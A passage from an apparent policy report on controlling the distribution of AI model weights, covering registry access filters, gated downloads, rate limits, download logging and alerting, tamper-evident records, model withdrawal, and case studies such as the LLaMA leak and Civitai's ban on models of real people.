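Docker acknowledges that users can get around the Registry Access Management filter by running a local proxy, manipulating the look-up of server names, or signing out of Docker Desktop if their company doesn't force them to stay signed in. Certain build tools also bypass the filter, and a policy change can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone. The filter covers only actions taken through Docker, so it can't stop an employee from uploading a file through a web browser. It is useful against mistakes, but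 a company worried about deliberate theft also needs controls on the network itself, which Docker recommends.

### Gated models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets a developer restrict who can download a model that anyone can see on the site. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a user who wants the files must log in, open the model's page in a browser and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask for other details, such as the user's company, country or intended use, and add a checkbox for accepting conditions. Scripts can download the files only with a token from an approved account.

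By default, the site approves every request as soon as the user shares contact details and agrees to the terms. Gorwa and Veale see some legal value in this agreement, because courts generally give more weight to terms a user has actively accepted than to terms merely posted on a site. If the developer switches to manual approval, each request waits until someone accepts or rejects it.

The developer can also automate the decision. When Meta first released Llama 2, users applied on Meta's website, and Hugging Face gave access to those whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. Other developers require payment for access. A developer could check passports or screen applicants against a sanctions list in the same way, and Hugging Face would only carry out the decision.

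Approval always goes to an individual, so if fifty employees of a company want the model, each has to apply. In practice, one approved employee can download the weights and put them on the company's internal storage, and the developer then knows the name of only one of the fifty users. Someone who changes jobs also keeps their access unless the developer hears about it. Approving organisations would fit commercial practice better, because a company can sign a contract and answer for its staff, but the host would then need to know who works there.

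A developer can end access in several ways, whichever mode of approval it uses:

- *Reject* blocks the user and prevents them from applying again.
- *Cancel* returns the request to the queue for another decision.
- *Reset* also ends access, but asks the user to accept the terms again and submit a new request. A developer might use it after changing the licence.

All of these stop further downloads from the repository but do not affect files the user already has. Rejection also applies only to an account, so a rejected user who opens another one with a new email address looks like a new applicant.

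The gate doesn't normally restrict members of the organisation that published the model. A developer can require them to request access too, though the organisation's administrators and the repository's creator keep direct access. This option matters for a company that stores a model on Hugging Face before release and doesn't want all its staff to have the weights.

### What an identity check can establish

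Rules about who may download a model usually depend on facts about people, such as their nationality, employer or purpose. A username and email address don't establish any of these. The table compares what a developer might want to know with what Hugging Face's form provides.

| Question about the applicant | What the form provides | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have they applied before under another name? | Nothing | An identity document |
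| What is their nationality? | At most a country chosen from a menu | A passport |
| Where are they? | An approximate location from the IP address, used only to exclude EU users | Proof of address |
| Who employs them? | Their own answer, or the domain of a work email | Confirmation from the employer |
| What will they do with the model? | Their own answer | A project description and references, which can still be false |

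Some licences prohibit distribution in the European Union, so Hugging Face has a setting that excludes users there. The site applies the setting indirectly, by checking the user's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. It therefore blocks an American on holiday in Paris but not a French citizen in New York, and anyone in Paris can get around it by routing their connection through a server in New York. Checking IP addresses may be adequate for a licence that restricts where a model is distributed, but it would be a poor way to enforce a rule about nationality.

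Gorwa and Veale point out that hosts didn't verify the contact details users gave, and suggest that asking for them may be closer to "friction theatre" than to a real barrier. They think login walls are unlikely to work unless the host limits how many accounts a person can open or ties accounts to real identities. Outside companies could do the verification, but small developers probably couldn't, because they have neither the staff nor much reason to do it.

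Stricter checks would delay legitimate users, reduce their privacy and sometimes deny them access. In a sample notice for applicants, Hugging Face mentions a wait of two to three days for manual approval. A developer that spent fifteen minutes on each of 10,000 applications would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Applicants would have to send identity documents to a company that could lose them. Students, independent researchers and people in countries with unreliable documents would find it hardest to qualify, even though most of them pose no danger. Some people, such as researchers who study extremist groups or live under hostile governments, also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

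Defenders of open access have a further objection, which is that a determined adversary needs only one copy from anyone who passed the check. Meta at first limited its LLaMA model to researchers, and a copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. From then on, the check burdened only people who obeyed it. If each of N recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is

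P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. Even if better screening made each recipient ten times less likely to leak them, the chance with 10,000 recipients would still be 63%. These numbers are invented and real recipients don't leak independently, but the number of recipients clearly matters at least as much as the quality of the screening.

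Some people object to gates, even ones that don't leak, because they can block legitimate uses. One user who protested against the removal of GPT-4chan wrote that "a model is a tool", and the same model could help researchers detect hate speech. GitHub's dispute over the Exchange code is a better example because the people who complained were professionals who use attack tools for defence. A gate also lets whoever controls it refuse people for bad reasons, and the removal of the Xi Jinping models makes this a serious concern.

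These arguments against strict checks are strong for a model that thousands of people will receive anyway, but weaker for a small release. Hugging Face describes early access to research models as a common use of gates. With a hundred recipients, a developer can verify each one and has a reasonable chance of avoiding a leak for some months. It can use that time to find out what the model can do before deciding on a wider release. Even with a small group, the developer can't be sure how recipients plan to use the model, because no document proves what someone intends.

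### Limits on the number and size of downloads

An operator who can't tell good users from bad ones could limit how much anyone downloads. According to Docker, Docker Hub allows an anonymous user 100 pulls in six hours and a user with a free account 200, while paying customers have no fixed limit. The anonymous limit applies to the IP address, so all anonymous users in an office with a single address share the same 100 pulls.

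These limits exist mainly to manage Docker's costs and encourage people to subscribe. A user who exceeds them gets an error message advising them to log in or upgrade. Docker had also planned to charge for pulls and storage, but in February 2025 it cancelled the pull charge and postponed the storage charge indefinitely. In April it also shelved a planned change to the limits, and Docker (2025) promised at least six months' notice before enforcing any future change.

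Docker counts a pull each time a client fetches a manifest, regardless of the size of the files it lists. An image for several types of processor counts once for each type the client fetches, and checking whether a new version exists doesn't count. When a user reaches the limit, Docker Hub refuses the next request for a manifest. Kimi K3 has 96 weight files, but if someone packaged it as one artifact, a single manifest would list them all. An anonymous user could then download the entire model using one of their 100 pulls.

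The table applies the limit to three artifacts of very different sizes and compares it with a hypothetical limit of 100 gigabytes per account per day.

| Artifact | Size | Data allowed by 100 pulls | Time for one copy at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's demonstration image | 29.7 MB | 2.97 GB | Less than a day |
| Gemma 3, compressed | 2.49 GB | 249 GB | Less than a day |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 156 TB | 16 days |

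For Kimi K3, the limit on pulls has no practical effect. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry about 27 terabytes in six hours, or 17 copies of the model, so the user would run out of bandwidth long before reaching 100 pulls. Engineers whose automated systems repeatedly fetch small images are the most likely to reach the limit.

A limit on volume suits large models better because it slows large transfers without affecting most software. A download takes S / (k × V) days, where S is the size of the model, V is the daily allowance per account and k is the number of accounts working together. One account needs about 16 days to download Kimi K3, while sixteen accounts need one day if each takes six of the 96 files. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on the rules for opening accounts, since a host that accepts any email address can't stop someone from opening sixteen.

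A download rate limit also can't distinguish legitimate downloads from others. Anyone who wants to run an open-weight model has to download all of it, so an honest university and a thief generate the same traffic. The university would have to wait two weeks or apply for an exemption, which would again require an identity check. Small and compressed models pass under the limit anyway, because download time falls in proportion to size.

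A volume limit is more useful on a private registry, where the operator issues the accounts and knows roughly how much data each one needs. The operator can set a low allowance for a person who normally downloads only code and a high one for the servers that run the model. An employee who tried to take the weights would then need many days or the help of colleagues.

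## Recording uploads and downloads

Access rules and limits stop some transfers, and a registry can record the ones that go ahead. An operator can use these records to spot a download that shouldn't have happened, although recording a download doesn't prevent copying.

Registries keep records in two forms. An event notification, or webhook, is a message the registry sends to another system after a push, pull or deletion. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, which an investigator can search later. Software teams mostly use notifications to start a build or deployment when a new version arrives, so many registries send them for uploads but not for downloads, which are usually the greater concern for model weights.

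### The fields of an event

Distribution is open-source registry software that Docker originally wrote, and both Harbor and GitLab build on it. Docker's *Work with notifications* gives a sample event for the pull of a small image called hello-world. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pull | What the client did |
| Timestamp | 9 March 2016 | When the event occurred |
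| Digest | sha256:fea8895f… | The exact manifest that the client fetched |
| Size | 708 bytes | The size of the manifest, not of the image |
| Repository | hello-world | Where the manifest is |
| Tag | latest | The label that the client asked for |
| Network address | 192.168.64.11:42961 | Where the request came from |
| User agent | curl/7.38.0 | The client program's description of itself |
| Actor | Empty | The username |
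| Source | xtal.local:5000 | The registry machine that created the event |

An investigator would most want the actor field, which is empty in Docker's sample. The reference page for version 3 of the code, pkg.go.dev's *notifications* (2025), defines the actor's name as the username associated with the request. If a registry lets people pull without logging in, it has no username to record. The network address is a weak substitute. The one in the sample is from a range that many home and office networks reuse internally, and even a public address may belong to a whole office or a proxy. The client chooses its own user agent, so anyone can fake it.

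The digest is more reliable, because an operator can compare it directly with a block list. But this event records the manifest's digest, which changes when someone repackages a model. Distribution records the weight files' digests in separate events. An optional setting also adds the digest of every listed file to the manifest's event, and a sample configuration in FrostFS's copy of the code turns it on.

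Besides pull, push and delete, version 3 has a fourth action, mount, which takes a file already in the registry and adds it to another repository without a new upload. Someone with access to a restricted repository could use a mount to put its weights into a repository that more people can read. This would produce no push or pull event for the weight file, so an operator who watches only for those two actions would miss it. The mount event does name both repositories.

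### How an event reaches its receiver

Distribution queues each new event in the registry's memory, with a separate queue for each receiver. When the event reaches the front, the registry sends it in an HTTP request. It retries until the receiver replies with a success code, then discards the event. In Docker's sample settings, the registry waits half a second for a reply, and after five failures in a row it pauses for one second before the next attempt.

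The queue exists only in memory, so unsent events are lost if the registry machine crashes or someone restarts the registry. Stephen Day, the Docker engineer who wrote this part of the software, called this the main caveat and suggested that a persistent queue could replace the in-memory one (design note in openSUSE's copy of the code, 2015). Each event includes an ID for the running copy of the registry. This ID changes at every restart, so an operator who sees a new one knows to check for missing events just before it.

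The receiver can also lose events, for example by reporting success and then crashing before it saves them. The registry follows redirects, so if a badly configured receiver redirects every request to a login page, the registry could get a success code for events that were never stored. Docker recommends placing the receiver close to the registry and having it write each event to disk before passing it on.

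Docker doesn't guarantee the order of events. A large registry runs on several machines, each with its own queues, and a machine with a backlog delivers its events late. A receiver might get notice of a deletion before notice of the earlier push. It may also get the same event twice if it saved the first copy but replied too slowly. The receiver can use each event's unique ID to discard duplicates and its timestamp to restore the order, provided the machines' clocks are synchronized.

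GitLab runs a large site for hosting code and uses registry notifications there to keep usage statistics. Its instructions for staff, *High Number of Pending or Failed Outgoing Webhook Notifications*, describe the notifications as "not critical" and their delivery as "best-effort". Staff get an alarm when too many events are waiting or the queue is growing too fast. The likely causes include network errors, faults in the application that receives the events, and bugs in the notification code.

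GitLab found one such bug in the retries. According to GitLab's *fix(notifications): retrying sink does not stop after threshold is reached*, the registry kept contacting a dead receiver indefinitely, which used up resources. GitLab added a setting for the maximum number of retries, which protects the registry but means it can drop an event without delivering it. That is sensible for usage statistics but would be a poor choice for a security record, because someone may be taking the weights during a long outage at the receiver.

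Another GitLab feature copies new images to a secondary site, and it depends on much more reliable delivery of notifications. GitLab tells administrators that the registry must notify the main site of every push for this copying to work. A lost notification could leave the secondary site without the new image.

### What a pull event proves

Distribution checks authorisation first, when it can refuse a transfer. It creates an event to report the transfer only after the request succeeds, as an older version of the code in openSUSE's archive shows. If the software then fails to pass the event on, it writes an error to its own log and completes the request anyway, so breaking the notification system doesn't stop downloads.

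Refused requests produce no event. Someone could try 500 stolen passwords without triggering a notification, and an operator would have to look for the attempts in the logs of the registry or the token server.

Push events have a similar limit. By the time a receiver gets the event for a new manifest, other users may already be able to pull the model, and they could do so before a check finishes. But clients upload the weight files before the manifest, and each finished file produces its own event. With a model as large as Kimi K3, a receiver could match the first file against a block list many minutes before the manifest arrives, then tell the registry to reject the manifest.

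A registry may record a download before the transfer takes place, because many registries redirect clients to separate storage for the files. GitLab's documentation, in a revision by Chandler, explains that the client still authenticates through GitLab but the data moves directly to and from storage. GitLab redirects by default when it uses remote storage, to reduce the load on its own servers. Docker's *Retrieve blob* also says that Docker Hub may redirect file requests to a storage location or a content delivery network, a group of servers that hold copies close to users.

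In this case, according to the version 3 code in FrostFS's archive, the registry sends the client the storage address and immediately treats the request as a success, which triggers the pull event. The event therefore proves that the registry gave out a link, but not that the client used it. Only the storage service can record how many bytes it sent and to which address.

The download link may work for anyone who has it. JFrog's *Direct Cloud Storage Download* describes how Artifactory, another registry product, replies to a download request with a signed link to cloud storage. The link is valid for 30 seconds by default, according to JFrog's *Configure the Artifactory Filestore for Direct Cloud Storage*. During that time, an approved user could pass it to a different machine. The registry would record the approved user's address and the storage service would log the other machine's address,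 so an investigator needs both records.

Without a redirect, Distribution sends the file itself and creates the pull event when it finishes. Even then, the event records the file's full size, not the number of bytes sent, and the code doesn't check whether the client disconnected partway through. A client that resumes after a broken connection can also generate several events for one file. Pull events are therefore an unreliable count of complete copies.

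### Which systems report downloads

The table compares the notifications of eight systems. "Push" includes any upload of new files, and the last column gives the main record of downloads.

| System | Push | Pull | Deletion | Where downloads appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notifications |
| Harbor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notifications and project logs |
| Docker Hub | Yes | No | No | Pull counts |
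| Quay (Red Hat) | Yes | No | No | Usage logs |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | Download counts |
| Amazon Elastic Container Registry | Yes | No | Yes | Audit log |
| Google Artifact Registry | Yes | No | Yes | Audit log |
| Azure Container Registry (Microsoft) | Yes | No | Yes | Resource log |

Even Distribution doesn't always report downloads. An operator can tell it to ignore chosen actions, and FrostFS's sample configuration excludes pulls.

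Harbor is the best equipped of the ready-made systems. Harbor's *Configure Webhook Notifications* lists the username, the manifest's digest and the time for each push, pull and deletion. It doesn't list the network address, which would help an operator spot a stolen account.

Docker Hub's messages contain less. The sample in Docker's *Webhooks* includes the tag and the person who pushed it, but no digest, so the receiver has to look up which manifest the tag points to on Docker Hub, and the owner may have moved the tag by then. Quay's sample push event, in Red Hat's *Repository events description*, includes the repository and its updated tags but not the user who pushed them.

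Hugging Face sends notifications about changes to repositories and discussions of them. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* lists five categories of event, none of which covers downloads. A developer with a gated model can see which users have access, but a webhook won't report when one of them downloads the files.

Users can also receive change notifications for other people's repositories, so a developer could follow the groups that publish popular compressed versions of its models. The notifications also cover changes to a repository's privacy setting, so a company that stores unreleased weights on the site could learn within moments that someone has made them public.

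Monitoring all of Hugging Face is harder because each webhook can send at most 1,000 messages in 24 hours unless the user arranges a higher limit, and the site was gaining over 3,000 models a day in 2025. Hugging Face can provide a feed of all events, but only to users who ask by email. A newer version of Hugging Face's *Webhooks* adds that the site retries failed deliveries and, if they keep failing, suspends the webhook and emails its owner, so a regulator using such a feed would need someone to check for those emails.

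Amazon's registry sends notifications of some actions and records every action in an audit log, CloudTrail. AWS's *ECR events now published to EventBridge* (2019) announced notifications for pushes and deletions, which customers could use to start a deployment automatically. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Container Registry events*, notifications now also cover security scans and copying between regions, though delivery is still on a best-effort basis. Pulls appear in CloudTrail as requests for the manifest and for a download link to each layer. A single push produces several types of log entry, from the start of the upload to the storing of the manifest.

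Google and Microsoft follow much the same pattern, but customers have to turn on the logs that record pulls. A company that turns them on only after discovering a theft has no record of the download it wants to investigate.

An audit log is better than a notification for reconstructing events weeks later, because the operator stores it and can search it by account, address or file. It gives a slower warning, though. CloudTrail usually delivers log files about five minutes after an action, and a client can download 375 gigabytes in that time at 10 gigabits per second.

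### A thousand machines behind one cache

A cache is a second server that stores copies of artifacts and supplies them without downloading them again from the original registry. Companies use caches to save time and bandwidth, and have particular reason to with large models.

Suppose a company runs Kimi K3 on 1,000 machines that fetch it through one cache. When the first machine requests the model, the cache pulls the 96 weight files from the registry. It then supplies the other 999 machines from its own disk. The registry records that one account downloaded 1.56 terabytes, although 1.56 petabytes move across the company's network.

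Counting manifest requests can instead overstate how many times the weights left the registry. If each machine requests the tag "latest", the cache may check with the registry every time whether the tag has moved. The registry could then record up to 1,000 manifest pulls, though the weights left it only once. Requests by digest avoid this, because the content behind a digest can't change.

An organisation can easily close the gap for its own caches. If a cache also runs Distribution, it can send notifications to the same receiver as the registry, and the source field distinguishes its events from the registry's. A developer can't configure a customer's cache this way, and the protocol doesn't require caches to report anything, so the developer would have to require reporting by contract and trust the customer to comply. Machines that read the weights from a shared disk cause no registry events.

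The registry's record still shows which organisation received the model, and that organisation can answer questions about its own machines. This may be enough for a gated release to a few dozen companies. In an open release, a cache may serve strangers, so the number of recorded downloads gives little idea of how many copies exist.

### An alert for a private registry

Records are most useful when the operator knows in advance what normal traffic looks like. Suppose a developer keeps a 1-terabyte model in a private registry that runs Distribution. The model has 60 weight files of about 17 gigabytes each. Twelve servers, each with its own account and a fixed address, should each pull every new release once.

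The receiver checks every pull event that has the digest of the release's manifest, its configuration file or one of its weight files. It raises an alert if:

1. the actor field is empty or names an account other than the twelve;
2. the request came from an address that doesn't belong to that account; or
3. the account has already fetched the same file since the release.

It also raises an alert if anyone mounts a weight file into another repository. An hour after the release, it counts the events. Each server should have produced 62 (one for the manifest, one for the configuration file and 60 for the weights), for a total of 744. If some are missing, either a server has failed or notifications have been lost, and the operator should find out which.

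The first condition should almost never apply, because the access rules should already refuse everyone but the twelve servers. If it does apply, those rules contain a mistake. The second and third are more likely to catch a thief who has stolen a server's password and uses it from elsewhere. None of them would catch an intruder who has broken into one of the twelve servers, where the weights are already on the disk.

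Whether the alert comes in time depends on connection speed. Copying 1 terabyte takes 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, 13 minutes at 10 gigabits and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits. The table shows the share of the model a thief would have when the download stops.

| Time until the download stops | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1 minute | 0.8% | 7.5% | 75% |
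| 5 minutes | 4% | 38% | All |
| 30 minutes | 23% | All | All |

The manifest's event comes first, and a working receiver should get it within about a second. A thief who already knows the files' digests can skip the manifest and request the weights directly. In that case, if the registry sends the files itself, the first warning comes when the first file is complete, after about 13 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. If the developer had stored the weights as a single 1-terabyte file, the warning would come only after the thief had all of it. Splitting the model into smaller files is an easy way to get an earlier warning.

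Many monitoring systems delay alerts so that they don't react to brief disturbances. In an example in Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies*, a web service has to respond slowly for five straight minutes before staff get an email, and one normal measurement restarts the wait. If a developer applied the same rule to download speed, a thief would have at least five minutes to copy the weights before anyone was alerted, and a thief who paused every four minutes would never trigger the alert. For a model this valuable, alerting on a single event makes more sense.

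The receiver should also block the account automatically, because an on-call engineer who needs half an hour to respond to an alert would be too late on any fast connection. Blocking the account at the token server prevents the thief from getting new tokens, but an existing token may work for another minute or more. At 10 gigabits per second, one minute is long enough to download 75 gigabytes. Downloads already in progress may continue until they finish, especially if they come from a separate storage service, so the operator also needs a way to close those connections.

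Automatic blocking makes false alarms expensive, because it can stop a working server from loading the model. Several ordinary events would set off this rule:

- A security scanner pulls the model to inspect it. Harbor's own sample of a pull notification is of this kind: the account belongs to the scanner Trivy, and a "scan completed" event follows three seconds later.
- A server loses its disk and fetches the model again, or an engineer replaces it with one at a new address.
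- A connection breaks and the client resumes, which produces a second event for the same file.
- A backup or replication job copies the repository.
- A client sends a HEAD request to check that a file exists. Distribution may report this as a pull, so the receiver should look at the event's method field and ignore HEAD requests.

If each of twelve servers has a 2% chance of needing a second copy after a release, about one release in five will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^12 = 22%). The operator can reduce false alarms by registering scanners and backup jobs in advance and by having engineers announce replacements. A message to the on-call engineer is probably enough for repeat downloads from a known address, but a download involving an unknown account or address justifies an immediate block.

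The rule depends on a short list of expected recipients, so it wouldn't work on a public host.

### What a regulator would need

A developer can tolerate some gaps in its own records, but a regulator who relied on them as evidence would need to know that they are complete and unaltered.

Event delivery is the easiest part to improve. Ceph's *Persistent Bucket Notifications Deep Dive* describes how Ceph, an open-source storage system, can keep notifications in a stored queue. Any of several servers can send them, and Ceph removes each one only after the receiver has acknowledged it, so a crash of one server doesn't erase them. A small gap remains because the final step of adding a notification to the queue can fail after the file operation has gone through. Ceph then logs an error and lets the operation stand.

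A stricter registry would release a file only after storing the record. Docker mentions a transactional design as a possibility for Distribution and warns that it may slow requests down. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter for a model that takes minutes to download. The more serious drawback is that a fault in the logging system would block every download, including those by hospitals or companies that depend on the model.

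Records also need to identify people. An actor field contains at best a username, which is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. Accounts for caches and automated jobs do not identify a person. A regulator would have to require each organisation to name someone responsible for each such account and to keep its own record of who used the weights.

To make alterations visible, an operator can link the entries of a log with a hash function. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H the hash function, each entry gets a value

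hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of data together. Changing an old entry changes its value and every value after it. An operator who controls the whole log could still recompute all of them, so an outside body should receive the latest value at regular intervals, say every hour. After that, the operator can't rewrite anything older than the last deposit without being found out.

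This protects entries that exist, but an operator could leave a download out of the log. A regulator could test for this by downloading models through ordinary-looking accounts and checking that each download appears in the log. If an operator omits 5% of downloads at random, 59 test downloads give a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. The test wouldn't catch an operator who hides only one favoured customer's downloads. Comparing the log with the storage service's traffic figures might reveal those omissions, provided a different company runs the storage.

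Better records also create a privacy problem. A list of who downloaded which models can reveal what a researcher is working on or what product a company plans to build, and a thief or a hostile government could misuse the list. European Union law generally treats usernames and IP addresses as personal data, so an operator needs a legal basis for collecting them and may not keep them longer than necessary. That limit makes it hard to justify keeping records long enough to contact everyone who holds a model years after its release.

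A regulator could limit the damage by requiring named records only for a short list of high-risk models. It could also have operators delete network addresses after some months but keep a contact address for each recipient. The operator could replace usernames with codes and leave the key with a separate body that reveals a name only for a stated reason. Deleting an entry would break the chain of hashes, so the personal details should stay in a separate file. The chain should contain only a hash of each record, computed with a secret random number. The operator can then erase the details and the random number without breaking the chain.

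## Withdrawing a model and the copies that remain

An operator may want to withdraw a model after supplying it if someone leaks it, a new law forbids it, or testers find a danger. The operator can stop its own registry from supplying the model, though this takes more than deleting a label, and doing so does not affect copies already downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw two API-only models completely in June 2026 because its customers had never held the weights.

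### Deleting a model from a registry

Suppose a registry offers a model under the tag "latest", and a user called Alice downloaded it last week. The table shows which requests still work after each step the operator might take.

| Operator's step | Request by tag | Request by the manifest's digest | Request for a weight file by digest | Alice's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the tag to another model | Gets the other model | Works | Works | Still runs |
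| Deletes the tag | Fails | Works | Works | Still runs |
| Deletes the manifest | Fails | Fails | May work | Still runs |
| Deletes the weight files as well | Fails | Fails | Fails | Still runs |
| Revokes Alice's access | Fails for Alice | Fails for Alice | Fails for Alice | Still runs |

Moving or deleting a tag changes only the label. As iximiuz Labs demonstrates, a client can still fetch the manifest by its digest after the operator has deleted every tag. Many companies request software by digest to get the same version every time, so the change wouldn't affect their systems. In some registries, however, deleting one tag also deletes every other tag in the repository with the same digest, as OpenStack's *Delete Image Tags in the Docker Registry* warns.

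Deleting the manifest removes the list of files but not the files themselves, so the operator should first note which files the manifest lists. iximiuz Labs also recommends checking whether other manifests list the same files, because deleting a shared file can break other artifacts that use it. This could easily happen with a fine-tuned model that shares some files with its parent.

Not every registry offers all of these steps. The Open Container Initiative's standard allows a registry to support deleting manifests but not tags. Docker says it added image deletion to Docker Hub's Image Management feature in February 2025.

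Deleted weights may stay on the registry's disk. Docker's *Garbage collection* explains that deleted content immediately becomes unreadable through the registry, but a separate program has to remove it from storage. This program scans all manifests, marks the files they list and deletes the rest. Docker advises operators to stop the registry or make it read-only while the program runs, since it might delete files from an upload in progress. Quay, Red Hat's registry software, waits for a set period after someone deletes a tag before it removes the files. Until the files are removed, an administrator or an intruder with access to the disk could still copy the weights, and backups may keep them for longer.

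The protocol doesn't stop a user from pushing the same files again, so the operator also needs a block list of the files' digests. The list will catch exact copies but not altered ones.

In an urgent withdrawal, the operator should refuse all pulls first, because this takes effect sooner than deletion. Before deleting anything, it should save the digests for the block list and the names of recipients from the audit log. It can then clear its own caches and ask recipients to delete their copies, including those in their caches, which will otherwise keep supplying the model to their machines.

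Withdrawing a model can cause the most trouble for users who never made a lasting copy. A hospital server that downloads the model each time it starts will fail at its next restart, while Alice's computer, which has a saved copy, will keep working.

### How quickly copies multiply

Suppose one person pulls a model, and everyone who has the files passes them to one new person a day. The number of copies doubles daily. After ten days there are 2^10 = 1,024 copies, but the registry has recorded one pull. More generally, if each holder passes the files to r new people a day, the number of copies after t days is

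N = (1 + r)^t.

Large files spread more slowly. Sending Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 35 hours, so a holder couldn't pass on one copy a day. Ten days would allow six complete rounds of doubling, turning one copy into 64. The compressed version of Gemma 3 takes only about three minutes over the same connection. File-sharing networks speed up distribution because users upload the pieces they have while they download the rest.

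The same formula suggests that slowing the spread early does far more than persuading people to delete their copies later. If 90% of the 1,024 holders delete their copies, about 100 remain, and at the old rate there will be 1,024 again in a little over three days. But suppose the operator withdraws the model on the first day, and this makes holders pass it on only once every ten days on average. Then r is 0.1, and after ten days there are two or three copies.

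Real copying is less regular. Most people never pass a model on, and growth slows once everyone who wants the model has it.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta's language model LLaMA spread in this way after a restricted release. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered it on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, all four total about 236 gigabytes, which would take just over five hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

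A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the whole package. BitTorrent users supply pieces of a file to one another, so no single operator could delete it. CyberScoop reported that several such links were soon circulating, and that someone had proposed adding one to Meta's own GitHub page. When Vice asked about the leak for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny it. The company acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended sharing models with researchers.

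Meta could still act against copies on the large hosts. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced on Hugging Face that Meta had asked the site to take down a page offering LLaMA, and invited both Meta and the page's owner to discuss the request in public. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about the repository llama-dl, which it said hosted the model or helped people download it. Meta added that most forks of the repository were also infringing, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the group.

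One letter was enough for all 403 repositories because GitHub records which repository each copy came from. No company has a similar record for BitTorrent or for files on private disks. Meta's requests probably made LLaMA harder to find for people who looked only on GitHub or Hugging Face, but nobody appears to have counted the copies or measured the effect.

### Docker Hub and Russia, 2024

Docker Hub began refusing Russian users on 30 May 2024. This is a different kind of case, because the files stayed on the registry and only some people lost access. The Record, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that Docker had given no notice and that users couldn't get in even through virtual private networks, which route a connection through another location.

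Docker cited US export controls in its error message and said it was blocking addresses in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, Sudan and Syria. Russia as a whole was not on the list, and Docker had not responded when The Record published its report, so it is unclear whether Docker meant to block all of Russia or did so by mistake. In the same message, Docker told anyone wrongly blocked to contact support, but a user near Moscow complained in the forum thread *Docker.hub is not accessible from Russia* that they couldn't reach the support page either.

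The Russian hosting company Reg.ru reports that Docker Hub later restored access but doesn't say when, so the length of the interruption is uncertain. Reg.ru still explains to customers how to use its local proxy in case Docker Hub refuses access again.

Users turned to mirrors within days. In *Docker hub doesn't work*, baf28 had set up two, one run by Google and one by the Russian hosting company Timeweb. They worked on a Linux computer but not on a home storage device. Such mirrors can stay up to date because Docker Hub still supplies new versions to everyone else. If a developer withdrew a model everywhere, a mirror would have only the old version.

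Mirroring a frontier model would also cost more. A mirror of Kimi K3 would have to send 1.56 terabytes per download, which would cost its owner $78 if bandwidth cost 5 cents per gigabyte. A company might pay this for its own staff, but a volunteer probably wouldn't pay it for strangers. BitTorrent avoids the problem by spreading the cost among its users.

### Civitai's models of real people, 2025

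The best figures on what happens to withdrawn models come from Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them (15%) were adapters that imitated real people. Users made nonconsensual sexual images with many of these. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, it acted under pressure from payment companies and cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

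Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. By July, over 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is roughly one in ten, but the exact share is unknown because both figures are minimums and the second includes only copies the reporter could trace. Before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had identified almost 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face, but its search method was different, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

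Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the deletions began. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. Announcing a removal in advance is fairer to uploaders, but it gives people time to make copies. For dangerous weights, it would be safer to suspend downloads first and hear objections afterwards.

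The archivists gave the models generic names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them on Hugging Face by searching for a celebrity. Users had to enter a model's old name, old link or SHA-256 digest on a separate website. The 404 Media reporter found the copies through this site, using a list of deleted models and their digests from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. Hugging Face could have checked the same digests against its own files. It did not answer 404 Media's questions, and its content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

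*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers a wider group of image models, those advertised by their makers for purposes that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. It found 23,947 such models on eight hosts up to May 2026, counting versions and copies separately. Most were for sexual content, and only 4% imitated real people. Hosts had mirrored 41% of the models from other sites, and 12% remained available after a ban on their original platform.

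The timing suggests that users react quickly to new rules. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned depictions of real people. The next day, many of these models appeared on CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hosts and has no published content policy. New uploads to Civitai hardly changed under the stricter rules, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May.

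CivArchive relies on other companies to store the files. Wang, Xu and Lin traced 3,820 of them to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files. A hosting company could therefore remove much of such an archive by acting against a few hundred accounts. It would have to inspect the files themselves, because 80% of the repositories had missing or empty descriptions.

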